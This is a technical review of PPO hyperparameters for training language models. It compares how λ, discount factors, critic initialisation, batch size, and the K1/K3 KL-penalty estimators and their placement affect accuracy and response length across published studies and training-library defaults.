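In training on human preferences, *Back to Basics* compared λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0 and found that the reward fell with every reduction. The paper's explanation is that a language model starts from a well-trained policy, so noisy updates are less likely to be destructive than in other areas of reinforcement learning, and the bias from a low λ outweighs the benefit of less noise. If the critic's target used the same λ, as in ordinary PPO, lowering it would also have made the critic worse, and the comparison would overstate the harm from lowering λ only in the policy's advantages.

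Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached a similar conclusion for long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 129,000 problems, using plain PPO with γ = 1, λ = 1, no KL penalty and a score of 1 or 0. They describe this choice of γ and λ as the ideal balance for large-scale training. Accuracy rose throughout, and so did response length. The 32B model outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which starts from the same base model, on three benchmarks after a tenth as many training steps. (The training data differed, so this result does not isolate λ.)

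The critic in these runs started as a copy of the base model with a randomly initialised value head, so its first predictions were meaningless, but no length collapse followed. This fits the explanation above that at λ = 1 the critic's prediction is only a baseline, so a bad critic makes the updates noisier without consistently favouring early endings. The runs don't test that explanation directly, because nobody ran the same system with a reward model as the starting critic.

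### Batch size and task length

Averaging over more responses reduces the noise from a high λ but not the bias from a low λ. Wei and colleagues tested the consequences in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared GRPO, which has no critic, with PPO at several strengths of bootstrapping, and varied the number of responses per update.

Their analysis concerns the direction of an update. The cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a batch of B responses, its expected value is approximately

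c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the alignment, the cosine we would get with unlimited samples. The noise scale ν is the variance of a gradient estimate from a single response, divided by the squared norm of the average gradient. Larger batches reduce the noise term but cannot raise the cosine above c.

Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has an alignment of 0.6 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 64 responses per update, PPO's expected cosine is 0.37 and GRPO's is 0.25. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.59 and GRPO's is 0.90. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 406 responses.

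The language-model experiments used a 3B model on mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and a 4B agent on terminal tasks. PPO used the length-adaptive rule, which relies more on the critic when α is smaller. The table gives average test scores for some of the batch sizes.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
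| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The critic helped when each update used few responses. In mathematics, PPO with heavy bootstrapping fell behind GRPO at 1,024 responses, while the versions with lighter bootstrapping matched it. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048. Each terminal result comes from a single training run.

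The team used simulated control tasks to vary task length alone, and gave the whole reward at the end, as in language-model training. In the simpler task, balancing a pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 responses per update when episodes had 5 actions, at 256 when they had 25, and at 65,536 when they had 200. In a harder task, controlling a simulated runner, GRPO never overtook PPO at 200 actions. Longer episodes make the gradient noisier, so a method without a critic needs more samples to catch up.

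The runner experiments also compared the gradients with a reference computed from about two million episodes. From update 500 onwards, the gradients from every version of PPO were less aligned with the reference than GRPO's, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The versions with heavy bootstrapping lost more of their alignment as training went on. These measurements support the explanation for control tasks, but nobody has repeated them for the language models.

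A critic also requires computation. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic took about another 50 GPU-hours, shared by all the PPO runs. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation.

In the mathematics experiments, the critic could read the correct answer and a worked solution, which the policy never saw. At the last token, it explained 97 per cent of the variance in the score, compared with 53 per cent for an ordinary critic without this information. Yet at α = 1.5, where there is little bootstrapping, the policies trained with the two kinds of critic differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. The paper does not report this comparison for heavier bootstrapping, where the critic's accuracy should matter more.

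### Why results on λ = 1 conflict

Batch size accounts for some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 problems and made a single policy update from all 8,192, which averages out much of the noise at λ = 1. Gong and colleagues used 4,096 responses per update and found almost no difference between λ = 1 and the length-adaptive rule. *VAPO*, which benefited from bootstrapping, used mini-batches of 512. Each of its updates would have about four times as much sampling noise as an update from 8,192 responses, although some of that noise averages out over successive updates.

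However, batch size can't explain all of the 12.5-point gap Yuan and colleagues found on AIME. Their λ = 0.99 relies very heavily on the critic, since it corresponds to α = 0.02 for a 5,000-token response. The heaviest bootstrapping Wei and colleagues tried was α = 0.1, which beat GRPO by about two points at most in mathematics. In the control tasks, where they did test λ = 1, it performed almost identically to α = 1.5 at every batch size. Wei and colleagues' results therefore give no reason to expect a large loss simply from moving to λ = 1.

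The studies also differ in the quality of their critics. A pretrained critic can make heavy bootstrapping worthwhile, whereas λ = 1 is safer with a critic that starts without pretraining, as in the runs of Hu and colleagues. But Gong and colleagues pretrained their critics too and saw no advantage for a length-adaptive λ over λ = 1, so pretraining alone does not determine which λ works better. The direct tests of critics help little here because they cover policies of at most 8 billion parameters, and the VC-PPO runs used a 32B model.

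Longer responses make the policy gradient noisier, which favours a lower λ. But when λ is fixed, they also contain more tokens whose credit barely depends on the observed outcome, so a bad critic does more harm. At λ = 0.99, the outcome still contributes appreciably to the first token's credit in a 200-token reply, but practically nothing in an 8,000-token solution. A value of λ that works for chat may therefore fail for long reasoning, or work there only because the critic is good.

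Chance may also have contributed to the low λ = 1 scores in the VC-PPO sweep. The scores on all three tests seem to come from one training run, so they are not independent results. If that run went badly for a reason unrelated to λ, all three scores would be lower.

The evidence supports λ = 1 as a safe choice when each update uses thousands of responses, and some bootstrapping when responses take a lot of time or compute to generate and the critic has been properly pretrained. A sweep of λ up to 1 on a language model, with the same critic at several batch sizes, would settle the question. Wei and colleagues came closest to this, but their language-model runs stopped at α = 1.5.

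### Why wrong answers can grow longer

In the first VC-PPO experiments, response length collapsed at λ = 0.95. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite effect in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it could not solve, so every response scored −0.5. The policy loss fell as responses grew longer.

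They explain this with a theorem about the average loss. Assume that the critic's predictions change little from token to token. With λ below 1, the final residual δ_T then dominates, and its weights over all the tokens add up to about 1/(1−λ). Dividing by the number of tokens T gives an average advantage of about

δ_T / [T(1−λ)]

If δ_T is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, this average is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss. For a correct answer the sign reverses, and a shorter response has a lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter.

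The theorem describes the value of the loss, but training follows its gradient. The program treats the length T of each sampled response as fixed, so it can't lower the loss directly by changing T. As evidence, the paper's plot has the same weakness, because a longer wrong response has a smaller average loss by arithmetic, whatever made it longer.

The effect on individual tokens is a better reason to expect the same result. With a nearly constant critic, the penalty for a wrong answer falls mostly on its last few dozen tokens, including the one that ends the response. Training therefore makes the model less likely to stop after a wrong answer and more likely to stop after a correct one.

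This also explains why the two experiments had opposite outcomes. On an unsolvable problem with a constant score of −0.5, an exact critic would predict −0.5 everywhere, and every advantage would be zero. If the final residual is negative, the critic's last prediction was too high, and with λ below 1 this error discourages stopping. The critic copied from a reward model predicted values that were too low on unfinished text, which encourages stopping. The direction of the length effect therefore depends on the critic's error as well as on whether the answer was right.

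Fatemi and colleagues propose using this effect in a second phase of training, on problems the model can sometimes solve, so that correct answers shorten its responses. They advise against λ = 1, partly because the bound on the error in their formula then grows in proportion to the length of the response. But they get that bound by adding up the absolute values of all the residuals. At λ = 1 the residuals before the last one telescope, so their sum is the difference between two of the critic's predictions. If the critic's outputs stay between −1 and 1, the size of this difference is at most 2, however long the response.

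### Discounts below one

Fatemi and colleagues also recommend adjusting λ and leaving γ at 1. A γ below 1 reduces the weight of distant residuals, as λ does, but it also changes the residuals themselves. If a critic predicts 0.8 at two neighbouring tokens, the residual between them is zero at γ = 1 and −0.0008 at γ = 0.999. If the prediction stays at 0.8 for 1,000 tokens, these residuals add up to about −0.5 at λ = 1. This problem affects a critic that predicts only the chance of success. A critic that has learned the discounted return avoids it, because its predictions rise towards the end of the response at the rate needed to cancel the effect of discounting.

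Discounting favors short responses, which others see as useful. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that training for reasoning may need γ below 1, because models can write needlessly long responses to trivial sums. It suggests, without experimental results, training with several discount rates and attaching an instruction to each one, such as "Work as quickly as possible" for the steepest discount. This would let users choose the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

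*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B using PPO with λ = 1 and different discount factors for different rewards. The correctness score has a discount factor of 1, while a separate repetition penalty has a factor of 0.99 in some runs and 0.999 in others. The length preference is built into the correctness score, which falls from 2 to 1 as correct answers get longer and rises from −10 to 0 as wrong answers get longer.

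The discount for the repetition penalty determines how far back the penalty affects tokens' credit. At 0.99, repetition that begins 500 tokens later has a weight of 0.007 in a token's credit, so the penalty falls mainly on the text just before the repetition. At 0.999, the weight is 0.61, so the penalty also falls on much earlier text.

The discount also limits the total penalty. If each repeated token incurs a penalty of 0.05, then 1,000 of them add up to 50 without a discount, far more than the reward for a correct answer. With a discount factor of 0.99, no token's credit can include more than 5 units of the penalty. The correctness score still reaches the first token in full. A program could discount the per-token KL penalty in the same way, so that each token's credit included the penalty for nearby drift from the reference policy but almost none of the penalty for drift thousands of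 tokens later.

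## Experiments that vary the KL penalty

Developers put the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. The standard PPO recipe puts it in the reward, so each token's credit includes the penalties on later tokens. Shah and colleagues say GRPO made it popular to put the penalty in the loss. The program then differentiates each token's penalty with respect to the model's parameters, treating the preceding text as fixed. Differentiation can't pass through the random draw of a token, so this gradient leaves out a token's effect on later penalties.

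### Two estimators of the same divergence

The program also has to estimate the divergence at each position from the one token it sampled. The K1 estimator is the log-ratio used so far. The K3 estimator adds two terms. With r = π_ref(y_t | s_t) / π(y_t | s_t), they are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Over the policy's own samples, r averages to one, so the extra terms don't change the average. They also keep K3 from being negative and usually make it less noisy. For example, suppose the reference gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the earlier policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

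| Token | Policy | Reference | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Both estimators average 0.193, the true divergence, and K3 varies about a third as much. But an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A over B. Raising it increases the true divergence at a rate of 0.222, so a correct penalty pushes the log-odds down at β times that rate. The next table gives the average push for each combination in this example, alongside what Shah and colleagues observed when training language models.

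| Estimator | Placement | Average push towards the reference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.222 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.078 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 0.300 | Stable |

When K1 is added to the loss, its gradient is ∇ log π(y_t | s_t), which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, so in principle the run has no KL penalty.

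Here, putting K3 in the reward moves the policy further from the reference. It penalizes B more than A, although the policy already writes B less often than the reference does, so the update makes B rarer still. The error can become very large for rare tokens. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, K1 is −4.6, which rewards a return to the reference, but K3 is 94. At β = 0.05, that is a penalty of 4.7, several times the reward for a correct answer. If the policy has instead raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, K3 in the reward moves it back toward the reference, but too weakly.

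Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference. The forward KL is also zero only when the two distributions match, so minimizing it still moves the policy toward the reference. If a program puts K3 in both the reward and the loss, the two gradient terms add up to −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222, the correct value.

### The four combinations in training

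Shah and colleagues first checked the gradient estimates on short binary sequences, where they could calculate the exact gradient. Only K1 in the reward gave a consistently small bias, and K3 in the reward gave the largest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Each model wrote five responses to each problem. A response's advantage was its reward minus a leave-one-out baseline, which is the average reward of the other four. This method uses no critic and no λ, and it credits every token with the whole observed return, as PPO does at λ = 1.

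With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05, where it performed about as well as with no penalty, and unstable at 1. The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about Qwen at 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that a term with a zero average still adds noise. The noise grows with β, because putting K1 in the loss amounts to subtracting β from every sampled token's advantage. With scores of 1 or 0, no advantage exceeds 1, so at β = 1 no response has a positive weight, and every update pushes down the probability of the responses the policy has just written. The effect of subtracting β cancels out over all the responses the policy could have written, but a batch contains only a few of them.

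Using the K3 estimator in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all four values of β in both models. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the estimator's high bias and variance.

Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on every test. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.2 per cent higher on mathematics and 19.1 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside its training. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9 per cent) than on science (3.7 per cent). These gains are relative, so a rise from 50 to 55 per cent correct would count as 10 per cent.

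The comparison uses the same β throughout, but the same β can give penalties of different strength. In the two-token example, the penalty is about a third stronger with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward. A smaller β gave better scores whether the penalty was in the loss or the reward, so part of K1's lead may come from its weaker penalty. The policies trained with K1 in the reward did end up with lower entropy and further from the reference by the forward measure, though Shah and colleagues don't think these differences explain the scores.

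A second comparison is better evidence about the gradient. At β = 0.1, the team also trained Qwen with each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient unbiased for K3 as well as K1. All three unbiased versions (K1 in the reward, K1 in both places and K3 in both places) beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and K3 in both places did best on science. K3 in the reward alone had ruined training, but adding it to the reward helped when K3 was also in the loss.

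These results don't show that the penalty itself raised accuracy. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a KL penalty did best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, which saves time by updating the policy on responses from an older copy. On arithmetic puzzles, runs with no penalty became unstable when the copy lagged by 5, 10 or 20 updates. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable at these lags, even with β at only 0.005.

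The two placements of the KL penalty could differ less with a critic and λ below 1. At λ = 0, if the critic's value estimates leave out the penalty, the KL part of each token's advantage would come only from that token's own log-ratio, even with the penalty in the reward.

### Charging each token for later drift

GRPO with the penalty in the loss also leaves later tokens' penalties out of each token's credit. It does this at any length, but the omission matters most in long responses. Suppose a response has 8,000 tokens with an average per-token log-ratio of 0.005. At β = 0.01, the first token's own penalty is about 0.00005, while the penalties from that token to the end add up to 0.4. A typical GRPO advantage has a magnitude of around 1, so the omitted penalties are large enough to matter.

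Yao and colleagues put it back with a method they call FRPO, which gives each token the weight

Â_t = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation) − β(log-ratio_t + … + log-ratio_T)

The program already has the log-ratios, so the correction takes about ten lines of code and no extra pass through either model. They tested it on about 12,000 mathematics problems with β = 0.01 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens, in groups of five. The main measure was pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct response out of 16. The table gives their average results on six mathematics tests, with the average accuracy of single responses in brackets.

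| Model | No KL penalty | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 (30.6) | 50.9 (30.6) | 52.2 (30.7) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 (42.5) | 68.3 (48.7) | 66.6 (46.5) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 (49.9) | 61.8 (45.7) | 72.6 (53.6) |

The correction helped a great deal on the largest model, slightly on the smallest, and not at all on the one in between, where the ordinary penalty in the loss did better on both measures. If the missing term were the main weakness of the usual method, the gain should appear at every size. The reported standard deviations come from resampling the responses, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The paper also doesn't list β for the runs with the penalty in the loss, so the two penalties may not have been equally strong.

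On the 30B model, the FRPO policy also finished with higher entropy and lower PPO-KL, a quantity that Yao and colleagues describe as drift from the reference. The higher entropy fits the larger gain in pass@16, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The drift result is less certain, because the name PPO-KL suggests the divergence between successive policies, which training programs usually record too. That is a different quantity from the divergence between the policy and its reference, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*.

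Yao and colleagues also tried subtracting the penalties from the reward before normalising it within each group, and training collapsed at all three model sizes. The collapse most likely came from dividing by the group's standard deviation, which the leave-one-out method used in the stable runs with K1 in the reward doesn't do. As derived earlier, this division distorts the KL penalties when every response in a group is correct. If the model solves a problem on 90 per cent of attempts, all the responses in a group of five are correct 59 per cent of the time.

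Two other results support this explanation. K1 in the reward was stable in the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues, which used Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. It was also stable in a leave-one-out run that made four updates from each batch. The runs that collapsed also made four updates per batch, so out-of-date samples alone don't explain the failure. However, the models and response lengths differed between the two papers.

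Whether training collapses with K3 in the reward may depend on β in a similar way. When Yao and colleagues used K3 instead of K1 in the sum of later penalties on the 1.7B model, average pass@16 was 52.4, about the same as with K1. That version multiplies K3 by the gradient of the token's log-probability, as happens when K3 is in the reward. But β was 0.01, a fifth of the smallest value at which Shah and colleagues saw a collapse.

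In one comparison on the 30B model, Yao and colleagues replaced the group-based advantages with GAE and kept the later KL penalties in both versions. The group-based version did better. Switching to GAE changes the baseline, the weighting of later rewards and the normalisation at once, so the result can't show whether applying the penalty at every token matters.

To test that, researchers would need to train the same PPO system twice, with a critic and λ below 1. One run would subtract the KL penalty at every token, and the other would subtract the total at the last token. Neither team made this comparison. According to the derivation, the results should not differ if each critic is exact, but should differ greatly if the critics are poor.

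### When the estimated penalty is negative

K1 is often negative for a single token, and this is harmless as long as the average is right. Its average can't be negative when the program scores the text with the same distribution that produced it. If some other distribution μ produced the text, the average of K1 at a position becomes

KL(μ ‖ π_ref) − KL(μ ‖ π)

The K1 estimate is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled text a higher probability than the current policy does. Suppose the reference generated the batch, giving A and B equal probability, and the program computes log-ratios from an updated policy that gives them 0.8 and 0.2. K1 then averages −0.223 per token, so the penalty raises the reward instead of lowering it. Yao and colleagues note that every sample-based estimator becomes biased when the policy that generated the samples differs from the one being scored.

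Out-of-date samples are one cause. Another is a restriction on sampling that the program doesn't apply when it computes probabilities. For example, a program might block the end-of-sequence token until a response has 50 tokens. The policy might give that token a probability of 0.9 and the reference 0.01, with both dividing the remaining probability in the same proportions. Every token that the sampler can draw then has a log-ratio of about −2.3. At β = 0.05, the KL term adds about 0.11 to the reward for each token, or 5.7 over the 50 tokens, which is more than five times the reward for a correct answer.

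A token's own bonus does little damage, because it raises the probability of a token that the policy makes less likely than the reference model does. The return-to-go causes the trouble, because it gives earlier tokens credit for leading into text with negative log-ratios and gives the choice to keep writing credit for every further token. With an average log-ratio of −0.01 and β = 0.05, another 1,000 tokens add 0.5 to the return, whether or not they help solve the problem. An accurate critic doesn't remove this incentive, because the bonus is part of the reward.

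Switching to K3 would prevent negative estimates, but using it in the reward would bring back the gradient problem described above. Scoring each token with the same probabilities that the sampler used is safer. Hugging Face uses K1 by default and records the average divergence from the reference during training. A clearly negative average over a large batch suggests a mismatch, because chance errors mostly cancel over so many tokens.

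### Response length

With matched distributions, the penalty can only lower the reward on average. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* that it therefore discourages long reasoning. They trained models with PPO at γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, with a KL coefficient that started at 0.05. As the derivation showed, their argument holds only if the policy also diverges from the reference on the extra tokens.

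To offset the penalty, Ye and colleagues add a length bonus. The reward is

0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × C / length

With the listed value of C = 1,000, and before the program rescales the rewards, the second term is −0.8 for a response of 250 tokens, −0.2 for 1,000 and −0.05 for 4,000. Lengthening a response from 250 to 1,000 tokens raises this term by 0.6, which is three quarters of the reward for a correct answer. If the average log-ratio were 0.01, the KL penalty on the 750 extra tokens would be 0.375, less than the gain. At the same log-ratio, going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens would raise the term by only 0.15 and increase the KL penalty by 1.5.

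Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses grew longer during training on mathematics only with the bonus, which also led the model to check its work and revisit earlier steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses on mathematics even without the bonus, but on programming problems only with it. Longer responses may also have improved accuracy. A 32B Qwen model trained with the bonus went from 13.3 to 23.3 per cent on AIME 2024, although that is a rise from only four problems to seven out of thirty.

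These runs don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the comparison adds or removes the bonus and keeps the penalty in place. A bonus of this size would probably lengthen responses without the penalty too. At λ = 0.95, errors in the critic can also favour or discourage stopping. The growth of Qwen's responses on mathematics does show that a KL penalty need not prevent longer reasoning.

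Response length can rise or fall when the KL penalty is removed. Responses became much shorter in the first runs by Yuan and colleagues and longer in the runs by Hu and colleagues.

K3 is never negative, so every extra token adds to the sum of later penalties that Yao and colleagues use. They tried to offset this by subtracting the batch's average penalty per token, multiplied by the number of tokens still to come in that response. They call this a baseline, but it depends on how many tokens follow, so it changes the objective by cancelling the average penalty for each additional token. With this change, average pass@16 on the 1.7B model fell from 52.4 to 47.9.

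They also observe that models trained with FRPO typically write longer responses than models with the penalty in the loss. If the KL penalty acted simply as a length penalty, FRPO should produce shorter responses, because it penalises early tokens for the drift of all the tokens that follow. However, the published examples come from a single AIME problem, and both methods include a KL penalty. A direct test would compare response lengths at several values of β, including zero, with λ = 1 and the same starting critic. It would use one task on which training without the penalty lengthens responses and another on which it shortens them. If the KL penalty acts as a length penalty, a higher β should shorten responses on both tasks. If it pulls the model towards the reference, a higher β should shorten responses on the first task and lengthen them on the second.

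## Settings used in published systems and training libraries

Most of the settings examined so far originated in three papers that OpenAI published between 2019 and 2022. Developers have since changed λ, the critic's initialization and the KL penalty, but have kept the discount factor at 1.

### The original recipe

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Story continuations were 24 tokens long and summaries up to 75. The reward was a reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio of the whole response.

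They gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's choices varied, and it keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score validly. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task, because people judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same β sometimes drifted by very different amounts, so in the style tasks the program adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target. It raised β by up to 2 per cent per step when the policy had drifted too far and lowered it when the policy had drifted too little. The targets were 6 and 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for a whole continuation, or about 0.25 and 0.42 per token.

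*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeats the first two reasons. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a per-token penalty intended to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. These are all reasons for having a penalty, but they don't explain applying it token by token, and none of them concerns the length of responses.

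The papers say even less about the discount. Ziegler and colleagues list γ = 1 among their training settings, and Stiennon and colleagues put it in a footnote, next to the remark that the reward model scores only complete summaries. The InstructGPT paper states that its advantage estimates use no discount. It also describes the task as a bandit problem, in which the model sees a prompt, gives one response and receives one reward. If the whole response counts as a single action, there is no delay to discount. (The paper does use the symbol γ, with a value of 27.8, but for the weight of an unrelated loss on ordinary text.)

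The choice of γ hardly mattered at these lengths. With γ = 0.99, the first token of a 24-token continuation would still have received 79 per cent of the final score. The λ of 0.95 that Stiennon and colleagues used also had a less extreme effect than it later did on longer responses. In a 48-token summary, the first token still receives the final residual with a weight of 0.09.

### Critics in recent systems

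GRPO needs several responses to each prompt, and the whole group has to wait for the slowest one. This is inefficient for agents, whose runs vary greatly in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or SAO, describes how much of a GPU cluster sits idle until the longest runs finish, and proposes a single run per prompt. A single run has no group average to use as a baseline, so SAO trains a critic.

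Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, also set γ and λ to 1 for a 122-billion-parameter agent at Tencent that can take more than 300 turns on a task. They trained the critic before the policy and gave it 30 times the policy's learning rate. The reward is the number of checks that the finished work passes, and it arrives once, at the final token. This report calls that a sparse terminal reward, while they call it dense because it has many possible values.

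*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) trains critics for models of up to 397 billion parameters. It sets the policy's λ with the length-adaptive rule from *VAPO*, but uses α = 1.5 instead of 0.05. This gives the observed outcome a weight of about one half in the first token's credit, instead of almost none.

Shen and colleagues also pretrained the critic on responses from several policies of different strengths, because a policy at the beginning of training writes few long, correct responses. They found that the critic's new output layer had far larger gradients than the rest of the network. Training programs commonly scale down the whole gradient when its size exceeds 1, which left the rest of the network with almost no update. They reduced the problem by raising that limit to 10.

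In agent training, the text also includes tool output, which the model did not write. SAO skips these tokens when it computes GAE, as *Li²SAO* (2026) explains, and the training library NeMo RL does the same. The exponent on λ therefore grows only with the tokens the model wrote, so a 5,000-token error log between two commands does not weaken the credit passed from the second command back to the first.

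### Library defaults and the settings side by side

The default PPO settings in TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, are close to the 2020 summarisation recipe. The defaults of γ = 1, λ = 0.95, β = 0.05 and four passes over each batch match those of Stiennon and colleagues, and the default response length is 53 tokens. PPO is now in an experimental module of the library.

NVIDIA's NeMo RL also sets λ to 0.95 by default, although it is configured for mathematics problems with responses of up to 14,336 tokens and no KL penalty. At that length, the first token receives practically none of the final residual. NeMo RL supports the length-adaptive rule, a separate λ for the critic and a period of critic-only training, but all three are off by default.

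The guide to NeMo RL describes the KL penalty both as a reward at each token and as a term in the loss. At the default β of zero, neither has any effect. A user who raises β may want to check whether the program applies both.

In the table, the first value of λ is for the policy's advantages and the second is for the critic's target. A dash means the table gives no value.

| System or library | Year | γ | λ (policy / critic) | β | KL placement | Critic starts as | Longest response (tokens) |
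|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 1 | Not stated (software default) | 0.03 or 0.1; adaptive for style | Reward | Value head on the policy, with zero weights | 24 or 75 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 | Reward | Copy of the reward model | Under 48 (task limit) |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1 | Not stated | 0.02 | Reward | Copy of a 6B reward model | 1,000 |
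| Yuan and colleagues (VC-PPO) | 2025 | 1 | 0.95 / 1 | 0 | None | Reward model, then pretrained | 8,000 or 16,000 (context) |
| Hu and colleagues (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 2025 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 | None | Base model with a random value head | – |
| Shan and colleagues | 2026 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 | None | Pretrained generative critic | – |
| Yang and colleagues (T1) | 2026 | 1 | 1 / 1 | – | – | Full-size critic, trained first | – (over 300 turns) |
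| Shen and colleagues (S3AC) | 2026 | 1 | 1 − 1/(1.5 × length) / 1 | – | Not in the reward | Critic pretrained on mixed policies | Above 20,000 |
| TRL defaults | Current | 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 | Reward | Value model that the user supplies | 53 |
| NeMo RL defaults | Current | 1 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0 | Reward and loss | Policy's starting model with a value head | 14,336 |

Apart from the library defaults, the values of λ in the table moved towards 1 as responses grew longer. *EVPO* (2026) treats γ = λ = 1 and a terminal reward as the standard conditions for training on checkable answers. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers got better results from PPO at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.95.

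### Where an episode ends

With γ = 1, a reward keeps its full value however late it comes, as long as it comes before the length cap cuts off the response. The cap is therefore a hard limit on the objective's horizon, and it can change which method of solving a problem is best.

Suppose a short method always finishes in time and is right 70 per cent of the time. A longer method is right in 90 per cent of the responses that it finishes, but 30 per cent of its responses reach the cap and score zero. Its expected score is 0.63, compared with 0.7 for the short method, so training favours the short method. If the developer raises the cap so that every response can finish, and leaves γ and β unchanged, the longer method's expected score rises to 0.9 and training favours it instead.

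Shen and colleagues set the value after the last token to zero, which is the usual practice. When a response is cut off at the length cap, this treats it as a completed episode. A program could instead use the critic's prediction, as if the model had been allowed to continue. The objective would then extend past the cap, but only to the extent that the critic could predict text it never sees in training.

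OpenAI's 2019 code always generated a fixed number of tokens, even after an end-of-text token, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of that code. For a story, the program looked for a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, removed everything after it and scored the rest. If it found none, it replaced the reward model's score with −1. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar rule for summaries, with a line break between tokens 55 and 75. In the code for the 2020 summarisation work, generation stops at the end-of-text token, so stopping is an action that training can reward.

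Later programs penalize unfinished responses in different ways. Ivison and colleagues give them a large negative score. TRL can instead subtract a constant from the score when the end-of-text token is missing. This setting is off by default, but TRL's documentation recommends it. Subtraction is a milder penalty than replacing the score, because an unfinished response can still score higher than a finished one. The documentation's examples use a penalty of 1 and show finished responses with scores of 3.9 and 6.8. With that penalty, an unfinished response that would have scored 6.8 receives 5.8, which is still more than 3.9.

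Unlike the KL penalty, NeMo RL's length penalty depends directly on response length. It applies near the cap as well as at it. By default, the buffer covers the last 2,048 tokens below the 14,336-token cap, and the maximum penalty is 1. If the penalty grows linearly across the buffer, as in DAPO, it starts at 12,288 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 13,312. NeMo RL also rescales scores to between −1 and 1, so the full penalty is half the difference between the scores for a right and a wrong answer.

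Another option is to leave truncated responses out of the update. NeMo RL calls this overlong filtering and also turns it off by default. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 and a response reaches the cap with a score of zero. At λ = 1, each of its tokens would normally get an advantage of about −0.7, but with filtering they have no effect on the update. This avoids penalizing good reasoning that was cut off, but it also removes a penalty that would train the model to finish within the cap.

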